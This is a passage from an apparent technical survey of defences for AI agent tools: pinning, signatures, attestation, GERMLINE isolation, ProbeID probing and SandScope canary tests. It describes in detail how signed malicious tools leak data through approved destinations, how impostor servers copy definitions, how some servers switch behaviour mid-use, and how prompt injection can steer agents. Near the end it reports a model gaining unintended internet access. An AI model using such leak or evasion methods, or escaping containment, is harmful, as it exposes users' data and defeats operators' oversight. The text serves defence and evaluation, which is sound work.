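The adapter does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. To accept a legitimate upgrade, a user starts a new session, which adopts the current list as its baseline. This is convenient, but a malicious change made between sessions also becomes part of the trusted baseline. A lockfile avoids this because its baseline persists until someone replaces it, though a reviewer who has approved many harmless rewordings may stop reading changes closely.

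Even a permanent baseline doesn't detect problems that were already in the first copy. If a description contained hidden instructions when it was approved, the pin preserves them, and every later comparison succeeds. DataStax's scan also looks for injected instructions and leaked secrets, so it may catch some bad first copies. Unlike comparing hashes, this search involves judgement and can miss problems.

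The client must also match each pin to the right server. jkelly-dev1 set up a second server that reported the name of an approved one and offered an identical tool definition. The client treated the second server's tool as approved when it filed pins under the reported name, but not when it filed them under the command used to start the server, which came from the client's own settings.

Pinning and signing tool definitions doesn't detect changes to the code behind them, as in postmark-mcp, or the changed responses that Chen and colleagues recorded under unchanged version numbers. A hash of the whole package would reveal new code in a server that runs on the company's own machine, but the company can't hash a remote server's package because it never receives it.

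### What a signature adds

Unlike a pin, a digital signature can help someone who has never seen a tool before, because it ties a release to its publisher. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the release's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the contents have not changed since the holder of the private key signed them.

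If Postmark had signed its official server and users had required Postmark's key, the imitation would have failed the check, because its author did not have that key. But a signature would not have protected users who accepted the author's own key, since the author could have signed the malicious version 1.0.16 as easily as the fifteen harmless ones. A pin on the package would have flagged version 1.0.16, but only as another update to review.

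Signed software has contained hidden code. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) cites the backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression tool, which reached users in releases signed by a maintainer. A signature on an old release also stays valid after researchers find a flaw in that release, so the host in the paper's experiments checks separate signed metadata that names the current release.

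Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was built, including the source code and the build process. It can reveal that someone built a package from code outside the public repository, but not that the repository itself contains a malicious line. The record describes one package and doesn't show which agents use that package or what other tools they have.

### Signed tools that leak data

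Aun and colleagues built a set of malicious tools to see how much damage a trusted publisher could do. Their attacker controls everything in a signed release, including its libraries and later updates. Each release passes the signature check and does its advertised job, but also contains code that leaks data. The company using the tool decides which data each destination may receive, and the attacker can't change those rules. The study covers only data leaks, not other harms such as deleting files.

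One of the tools reads scanned documents using an outside text-recognition service. The company allows the service to receive invoices but not salary records. The tool keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and adds it to its next request about an invoice. The tool's signature is valid and the service is an approved destination, so checking them would not stop the request. If a single call includes both documents, a malicious tool can leak the salary sheet without storing anything.

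The researchers' defence, GERMLINE, doesn't try to recognise malicious code. It controls which data the code can see. Every item *x* has a set of labels, ℓ(*x*), and every destination *d* has a clearance, *c*(*d*), which is the set of labels it may receive. An item may go to a destination only if

```text
ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)
```

In the example, the invoice has the label "finance", the salary sheet has the label "hr", and the text-recognition service has clearance only for "finance". A call that includes both documents proceeds as follows:

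1. GERMLINE has already started the tool in a clean process, the germline, which never receives any user data.
2. It makes a copy of that process for the text-recognition service and gives it the invoice. The salary sheet appears only as a name with no contents.
3. A trusted program called the broker sends this copy's request to the service, records the reply, and shuts the copy down.
4. GERMLINE makes another copy for the agent, which may see both documents, and gives it both.
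5. If this copy tries to contact the service, the broker compares its request with the one already sent but doesn't deliver it. The copy receives the recorded reply if the requests match and a blank placeholder if they differ.
6. The copy returns its result to the agent, and GERMLINE shuts it down as well.

The malicious code still runs, but the only copy that can reach the service has no salary data to send. The researchers prove that this holds for any signed release if the labels are right and the operating system and broker work correctly. The proof excludes leaks through the timing of requests.

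GERMLINE chooses which copies to make based on the destinations that the tool declares in advance. If the choice depended on which destinations the tool contacted, a tool could leak information by sending or withholding a request. In a test of that weaker design, an outside service recovered all 64 bits of a secret this way, but it recovered none when the destinations were fixed in advance.

The main experiment had 51 attack cases, each repeated three times. The researchers planted random strings in the protected data and counted a leak whenever one reached a destination that should not have received it.

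| Protection | Runs with a leak, out of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature and pinned publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, with labels on each tool's output | 108 | 70.6% |
| Also restricting files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| Also starting a new process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| GERMLINE with one copy holding all the data | 9 | 5.9% |
| GERMLINE | 0 | 0% |

In six of the 114 runs in the top row, the agent itself forwarded the data and the tool leaked nothing. All 52 malicious releases in the collection had valid signatures. Other checks before installation also missed many of them. A code scan flagged one after the researchers disguised the code, and a short trial with decoy data flagged 28.

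The researchers also compared GERMLINE with MCPGuard-Dynamic, a recent defence from Meta that limits the files, programs and destinations a tool can use. Four of its seven configurations add controls in the operating system's kernel, and these blocked a direct connection to an unapproved address every time. The other three let it through. The text-recognition tool leaked data in all three trials under every configuration because it used an approved address, and MCPGuard is not designed to stop such leaks. GERMLINE prevented the leak in all three of its own trials.

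The results were similar for another 91 malicious tools, which the researchers generated with a language model. A list of approved destinations stopped the 71 that sent data to an attacker's server but none of the 20 that sent it to an approved destination. GERMLINE stopped all 91. The researchers created every attack in both collections, so these results show which kinds of leak each defence can stop, but not how often such leaks occur.

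To check that GERMLINE doesn't break ordinary tools, the researchers made 780 calls to four unmodified official MCP servers:

| Server | Tools tested | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 400 |
| Fetch | 1 | 200 |
| SQLite | 3 | 90 |
| Git | 3 | 90 |

Every call returned the same output as the unprotected server, apart from the current time. The median time per call rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds to 39.0–110.3 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the seconds a model may take to reply. The Git server needed a small exception to the file restrictions before it would start. The 780 calls covered only nine tools, so they are better evidence that those tools work reliably than that most tools would.

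Because GERMLINE discards every copy, a tool that keeps notes in its own memory loses them unless its developer changes it to store them through the broker. GERMLINE also can't copy a tool that runs on another company's server, so it treats any reply as if it might contain everything that server was ever allowed to see. In one test, this blocked all three public posts by a harmless remote tool, whereas ordinary labels blocked only one.

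A defense can also prevent a leak without finding the malicious tool. GERMLINE recorded a suspicious difference between copies in only 12 of the 153 runs, because usually no copy had both the secret data and a reason to act differently. A company could therefore use a malicious tool safely for months without learning that it should remove the tool.

### What signed definitions and hardware attestation cover

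Several proposals would sign something closer to what the model reads. *ETDI* (2025) proposes signed tool definitions with fixed version numbers. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), the provider signs each tool's schema, permissions and metadata, and any functional change requires a new signature and a new approval. This combines the benefits of a signature and a pin, but a provider could still change the tool's code without changing the signed definition.

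*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) uses a signed statement about the server instead. The statement gives the server's identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle, but it does not include the tool definitions. The agent's host checks the signature against a list of trusted keys. A separate allowlist names the tools that the agent may call on each server, so a host can approve a server without accepting every tool it offers. For example, it could connect to Gmail's server to search and draft messages but refuse a call to delete them.

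*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate meant to cover an agent's whole set of tools. The certificate contains a hash of a list that gives each tool's identifier, version, permissions and own hash. Before granting access to a password or another protected resource, a verifier hashes the current list and refuses if the result differs. If an agent certified to write and test code acquires a web browser, its certificate stops working. For open-source tools, the list includes a hash of the source code. For closed-source tools, it includes only a hash of the public description, so the code on a remote server could change and the agent would still pass the check.

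Hardware attestation addresses the different problem of knowing what is running on someone else's machine. Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware or its firmware computes a hash of the program, known as a measurement, and signs it with a key that the program's operator can't use. *They don't care about this* (2026) describes how a verifier then checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a trusted copy. A match shows that the expected program is running on genuine hardware.

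What this proves about an agent depends on which program the hardware measured. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the hardware measures a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's output for unsafe content. It doesn't measure the agent, which the developer loads afterwards, so the developer can keep the agent's design secret. Verification caught all 210 simulated attempts to alter the guardrail, the signed evidence or the response. But one of the guardrails used caught only 54% of unsafe examples, so a response can come with valid proof and still be harmful.

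*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests the software on a tool's server at the time of a call. If a company approved a server for updating support tickets and the provider later reverted it to a version with a known flaw, the user's login would still work, but the system would refuse the call because the software no longer matched the approved version. In tests, the full system blocked every type of attack tried and allowed every legitimate task, though most of the tests used simulated evidence rather than evidence from real hardware.

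*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the agent's model, its pinned tools and a hash of its system prompt before the model runs. The check also exists only as a simulation, which identifies a tool by its module and function names and doesn't measure the program itself. It happens once, when a request first arrives, and doesn't cover other agents the request reaches later.

| Proposal | What it attests | Does it cover a running agent's tools? |
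|---|---|---|
| Build provenance | The source and build process of a package | No, one package |
| *ETDI* | The definition and permissions of a tool | No, one tool |
| Metere | The identity and data clearance of a server | No, but a separate allowlist limits the tools on each server |
| Zhou | A list of the agent's tools | Yes, if the list is complete |
| Jin and colleagues | The guardrail that checked a response | No, the hardware doesn't measure the agent |
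| Ding and colleagues | The server software that handles a call | No, one server for one call |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | The model, pinned tools and system prompt | Only the pinned tools, when a request first arrives |

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that someone must verify which tools an agent can invoke, as well as the hardware. Zhou makes the same point by noting that an agent can pick up new tools from an MCP server while its program stays the same, so a measurement of the program would still match.

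An attested list of tools can be incomplete, because someone has to produce the list. In Zhou's published procedure, the verifier receives it as an input. If the file assistant's developer compiled the list from the definitions sent to the model, it would leave out `delete_file`, which the framework can still run. The certificate would be valid and the hashes would match, but the agent could delete files.

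## What does testing a tool's behaviour prove?

Hashes and signatures identify a definition or a program but don't show what it does. An auditor can also call the tool with test inputs and watch the results. Such a test can catch changes made under an unchanged version number, like the seven Chen and colleagues found in their eleven-week census. Their October 2026 paper also presents ProbeID, a method for running these tests and interpreting the results.

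ProbeID is for an agent that searches a public registry for a tool and finds several with the same name, description and input schema. One is the tool the company approved, and the others are impostors with copied definitions. Hash pinning can't tell them apart because the definitions are identical, so ProbeID compares their responses. It can also check a single tool, in case someone has replaced the program behind an approved name.

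### Comparing a tool with its recorded responses

1. When the company approves the tool, ProbeID sends it a large set of test inputs, or probes, that fit its schema. They include values at the edges of the permitted range, each fixed option, and calls with and without the optional arguments. ProbeID stores every probe with the tool's response in a collection called the bank.
2. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID picks some of these probes at random, keeps its choice secret, and sends them to every candidate. It doesn't need access to the original tool at this point because it has the recorded responses.
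3. ProbeID ignores differences that don't matter, such as timestamps and the order of fields. It then gives each response a distance from the recorded one, between 0 for a match and 1 for a complete mismatch, and averages the distances for each candidate.
4. ProbeID accepts the candidate with the lowest average if that average is low enough and the next candidate is clearly further away. Otherwise it abstains, and the application can ask a person to decide. When there is only one candidate, ProbeID checks only that its average is low enough.

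Suppose a unit converter returns five fields: the original number and unit, the converted number and unit, and the type of conversion. An impostor that changes only the converted number gets four of the five fields right, so its distance on that probe is 1/5. Exact comparison, a simpler rule, would give it a distance of 1 because the responses are not identical.

The choice of probes has to be secret because an impostor's author who knew them could make it answer those inputs correctly and all others wrongly. Chen and colleagues tried this with an impostor that knew a fixed set of probes, and ProbeID abstained every time. They also tried an impostor that copied the genuine tool on half of all inputs, without knowing which ones ProbeID would pick. ProbeID identified the genuine tool in 70% of trials with two secret probes and in all trials with eight.

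The probes become less secret with use, because an impostor can record every probe its server receives. If ProbeID sends the whole bank at each check, the impostor could collect all the probes in one check and prepare for the next.

### How many probes are enough?

Chen and colleagues prove that choosing the nearest candidate gives the right tool with probability at least 1 − δ if

```text
m > (2/γ²) · ln(2(n + k)/δ)
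```

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *m* is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- *n* is the number of tools in the registry before any impostors arrive.
- *k* is the largest number of impostors that someone might add, so there are at most *n* + *k* candidates.
- γ is the margin. Every wrong candidate's expected distance from the recorded responses must exceed the right candidate's by at least this much.
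- δ is the highest acceptable probability of choosing a wrong tool.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

For a margin of 0.5 and a 5% risk of error, 2/γ² is 8, and the formula gives

```text
 10 candidates:  8 × ln(400)   ≈ 47.9, so 48 probes
100 candidates:  8 × ln(4,000) ≈ 66.4, so 67 probes
```

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 raises the probes needed for each from 48 to only 67, though the total number of calls rises from 480 to 6,700. The margin has a much larger effect on the number of probes. With a margin of 0.1, ten candidates need 1,199 probes each instead of 48.

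The proof works because the average of many independent measurements is usually close to its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average of *m* distances is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). If every candidate's average is off by less than half the margin, the right tool must have the lowest average. Adding these bounds over all the candidates gives the formula.

The formula assumes that ProbeID draws the probes at random and that the result of one probe doesn't affect the next. Drawing at random from the bank satisfies the first assumption, but the guarantee then covers only the inputs in the bank. A tool that keeps state between calls violates the second assumption. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that added one at each call and an impostor that added two. When all the calls shared one session, even the genuine counter no longer matched its recorded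 totals, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When they started a fresh copy of the tool for each set of probes, ProbeID chose correctly in all 30.

The formula also assumes that the right tool is among the candidates and that the margin is known. The attacker decides how much the impostor differs, so the company can't know the margin in advance, and the version of ProbeID that can abstain doesn't use it. That version instead requires a minimum gap between the best two candidates, which depends on the number of probes. This keeps the probability of accepting a wrong tool below δ as long as every impostor differs at least slightly on the probes.

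That limit applies to all checks, including those where ProbeID abstains. If ProbeID decided only one check in ten, half of its decisions could be wrong without exceeding a 5% limit.

### Results on stored responses and in a working agent

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on stored responses from real web services. Each of the 450 cases had one genuine tool and eight impostors with copied descriptions and altered responses. With at most 12 probes, ProbeID chose the genuine tool in 95.6% of cases. Methods that read only the descriptions chose it in 11.1%, the same as guessing among nine tools. In all 20 of ProbeID's misses, at least one impostor matched the genuine tool on every available probe, and the researchers counted such ties as errors.

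These cases were a fairly easy test of methods for comparing responses. On a larger set built in the same way, exact comparison and ProbeID's distance both scored 0.952, and even a rule using only each response's type and length scored 0.927. ProbeID's distance was more useful with added random noise. When each value in a response had a one in five chance of changing, exact comparison fell to 0.641, while ProbeID's distance scored 0.927 and another statistical comparison scored 0.949.

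The 0.956 doesn't test the formula either, because these probes came in a fixed order and not from random draws.

In the second experiment, an agent worked on 16 tasks with servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced each server with an altered version that had the same tool definitions. They then repeated the agent's calls on the original servers to find which results were wrong. A task counted as tainted if the agent received at least one wrong result.

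| Check before a tool's use | Calls with a wrong result | Tainted tasks, out of 16 | Probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 | 0 |
| ProbeID's distance, up to 32 probes | 35 | 13 | 8,398 |
| ProbeID's distance, up to 512 probes | 20 | 9 | 126,428 |
| Exact comparison, up to 32 probes | 22 | 8 | 8,412 |

With up to 512 probes, ProbeID refused 102 calls to altered tools and none to the original ones. The researchers ran this setting and the unprotected one three times each, and the number of tainted tasks was the same every time. Exact comparison achieved similar results with about a fifteenth of the probe calls, because the altered tools usually changed one field of a longer response. A difference of one task in a single run is too small to show that it protects agents better.

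The benchmark scored every task as a success, even when the agent had received wrong results. A company that monitored only whether its agent finished its tasks would not have noticed the altered servers.

### Changes that the probes missed

With 512 probes, all 20 remaining wrong results came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the user has already stored under a name. ProbeID's probes used made-up names, so the original and altered versions of the tool both reported that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converts several quantities at once. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for its complicated input, and none of them used an altered conversion.

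Both tools matched their recorded responses exactly and would have passed any number of such probes. A tester who stored a matrix and then asked for its determinant could have found the first change in far fewer than 512 calls.

A change that affects few inputs is also easy to miss. If an altered tool gives the right answer on a share ρ of inputs, the probability that *m* random probes all miss the change is ρ^m. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer needs 59 probes if one answer in 20 is wrong, and 2,995 if one in 1,000 is.

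One wrong answer may not be enough for ProbeID to reject a tool, because it allows for some random variation. In a later study with new probes, ProbeID accepted 14 of 22 tools that gave wrong answers to one input in 20. A stricter rule, which the researchers added after seeing these results, caught all 14. It also refused every harmless update that changed an answer, such as one that reworded an error message. After each such refusal, someone has to review the update and record a new set of responses.

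The calculation also assumes that wrong answers are spread at random, but an attacker can choose when a tool misbehaves. Chen and colleagues tested a tool that should release a secret only to callers with a valid token, a kind of digital password. ProbeID detected an impostor that accepted any token, because some probes contained invalid ones. If the impostor had accepted just one extra token, known only to its author, random probes would almost never have detected the impostor.

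Some harmful effects never appear in a tool's response. If a company had used ProbeID on postmark-mcp, the version that secretly copied emails would presumably have returned the same confirmations as the previous version, so the distance between the two would have been 0. The formula has no solution when the margin is 0, because no number of probes can distinguish two tools whose responses are identical.

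To find that leak, a tester would have had to inspect the server's request to Postmark's email service, which would have contained the extra recipient. Even that inspection may miss a leak that depends on earlier calls. A tester who gave only invoices to Aun and colleagues' text-recognition tool would never see it leak a salary sheet, however closely he monitored its connections.

### Following sensitive data with SandScope

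Another kind of test checks whether a tool reveals data that it should not. SandScope, a program that Tan, Hao and colleagues present in *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), plants unique strings called canaries where a tool might find sensitive information. It puts them in a folder of test files, in the arguments of its test calls, and in environment variables, where servers often keep passwords.

SandScope then calls the tool and searches for the canaries in the text that an agent would pass to its model. The search also recognises parts of a canary and a few simple encodings. A match, called a witness, proves that data can travel from that source to the model, where prompt injection could make the agent send it elsewhere with another tool.

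How well SandScope isolates a tool depends on how the tool is built. If the tool can run as WebAssembly, a portable code format designed for restricted environments, it can access only the variables and folder that the tester permits, and it has no network access by default. Other MCP servers, including most of the real servers in the study, run as ordinary programs without these limits, so Tan and colleagues advise testers to put them in a separate sandbox.

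The researchers first tested SandScope on 30 small programs written for the purpose. It found 16 of the 18 planted problems and raised no false alarms, which gives a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.889. The two programs it missed imitated malware that contacts an attacker's server. Their output showed no sign of that contact, and SandScope does not monitor all network traffic.

Real servers were much harder to test. From 100 popular repositories, SandScope could prepare 91 for testing but completed a basic scan of only 35. Of the other 56, 31 failed to start, 19 failed to build, and six had calls that failed or timed out.

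SandScope then tested the 35 repositories more thoroughly. It chose tools that seemed to read or list information and avoided any whose names or descriptions suggested deleting, writing or running something. Thirty-three of the repositories ran again, and SandScope found 60 witnesses in 12 of them.

Some of the witnesses are harmless. One server only repeated a test argument in an error message, which gave the model no new information. But another returned the canary from its environment variables, where a real installation might have kept a password.

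Tan and colleagues also compared the tools' descriptions with signs of network activity during the tests. They saw such activity in nine of the 33 repositories, four of which had no tool described as using the network. They saw none in the other 24, but 14 of these had tools described as able to communicate with outside services. An auditor who inferred from the lack of activity that those 14 never use the network would probably have been wrong about most of them.

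### Other tests of servers and skills

Several other research teams published behavioural tests in 2026, with different aims. According to Chen and colleagues, FlowGuard sends valid inputs to a server to collect evidence of vulnerabilities, and MCPShield checks a tool's behaviour against its own description. Neither compares the responses of several candidates with those recorded from a trusted tool.

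*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) studies servers that return correct data for a set number of calls and then start to return false or incomplete data. A test that ends before the switch will not detect the change. The paper's defence, SHIELD, therefore monitors the server while the agent is running. It builds a baseline from the server's early responses and blocks later ones that differ from it.

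The SHIELD evaluation covered six models and 360 tasks. When an agent received an altered response, the attack succeeded 69.5% of the time without SHIELD and 42.7% of the time with it. SHIELD did worst against empty responses, because it can't restore data the server withholds. It also struggled when a server returned genuine data about the wrong subject, such as another company's share price. Those attacks still succeeded 74.0% of the time, because nothing about the data looked unusual. ProbeID could catch such a swap if its bank held the right answer to the same question, but share prices change every day.

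*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes Corvus, a scanner for MCP servers on the public internet. One of its tests requests a server's tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and requests the list again. This can catch a server that changes its definitions quickly, but not one that waits an hour.

*MCPGuard* (2026), which is separate from Meta's defence of a similar name, tests whether servers follow the protocol's rules. All 32 public servers in its trial accepted two malformed values while connecting. This is a fault in how the servers check messages, and it is weak evidence of what their tools can do.

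*MalSkillBench* (2026) tests agent skills by running an agent in a sandbox. The tester gives the agent a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose and looks for a harmful behaviour that the tester already expects. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the skill may be harmless, but the agent may also have ignored the skill, or the skill's script may have crashed. Wu and colleagues' method doesn't run the skills, so it can find behaviour that no test request would trigger, but it can't confirm that the behaviour ever happens.

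| Test | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeID | Current responses with those recorded at approval | Effects outside the response, and inputs outside the bank |
| SandScope | Text that reaches the model with planted canaries | Heavily altered data, and tools it does not call |
| SHIELD | Later responses with earlier ones | Normal-looking data about the wrong subject |
| Corvus, list test | Two copies of a server's tool list | Later changes, and new code behind the same definition |
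| *MalSkillBench* | A skill's behaviour with what the tester expects | Behaviour that nobody expected |

### What a test can rule out

A single successful call proves that an effect is reachable. If the file assistant's `read_file` returns a file from outside the project folder, the model can read that file. The result applies to the version, account and settings that the tester used. An ordinary user's account might not have permission to open the same file.

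A failed call proves much less than a successful one, because an assistant that rejects 1,000 paths outside the permitted folder may still accept another. The tester also learns nothing about effects nobody looked for, such as an extra copy of the file on another server. Testing tools one at a time misses flaws that appear only when tools are combined, and most of the flaws ChainFuzzer confirmed needed several tools.

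A developer needs an argument that covers every input to rule out an effect. The check in the repaired `load_text` applies to every path, so a reviewer can reason about all of them at once. A developer can also prevent the effect with a restriction outside the program, for example by running the assistant under an account that cannot delete files. A test can then confirm that the operating system blocks one deletion, but showing that it will block all of them requires reasoning about how its permissions work.

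Barriers of this kind can have flaws too. After a model gained unintended internet access, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it continually tests the containment of its training systems, according to *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

An inventory should record the test as well as the verdict. Testing alone can't support an entry like "No network access", because that covers everything the tool could do. The tester can support a narrower entry, such as "No outside connections in 200 calls to version 1.4, using test files and no login". The next auditor can also see from this entry that nobody has yet tried the tool with a login.
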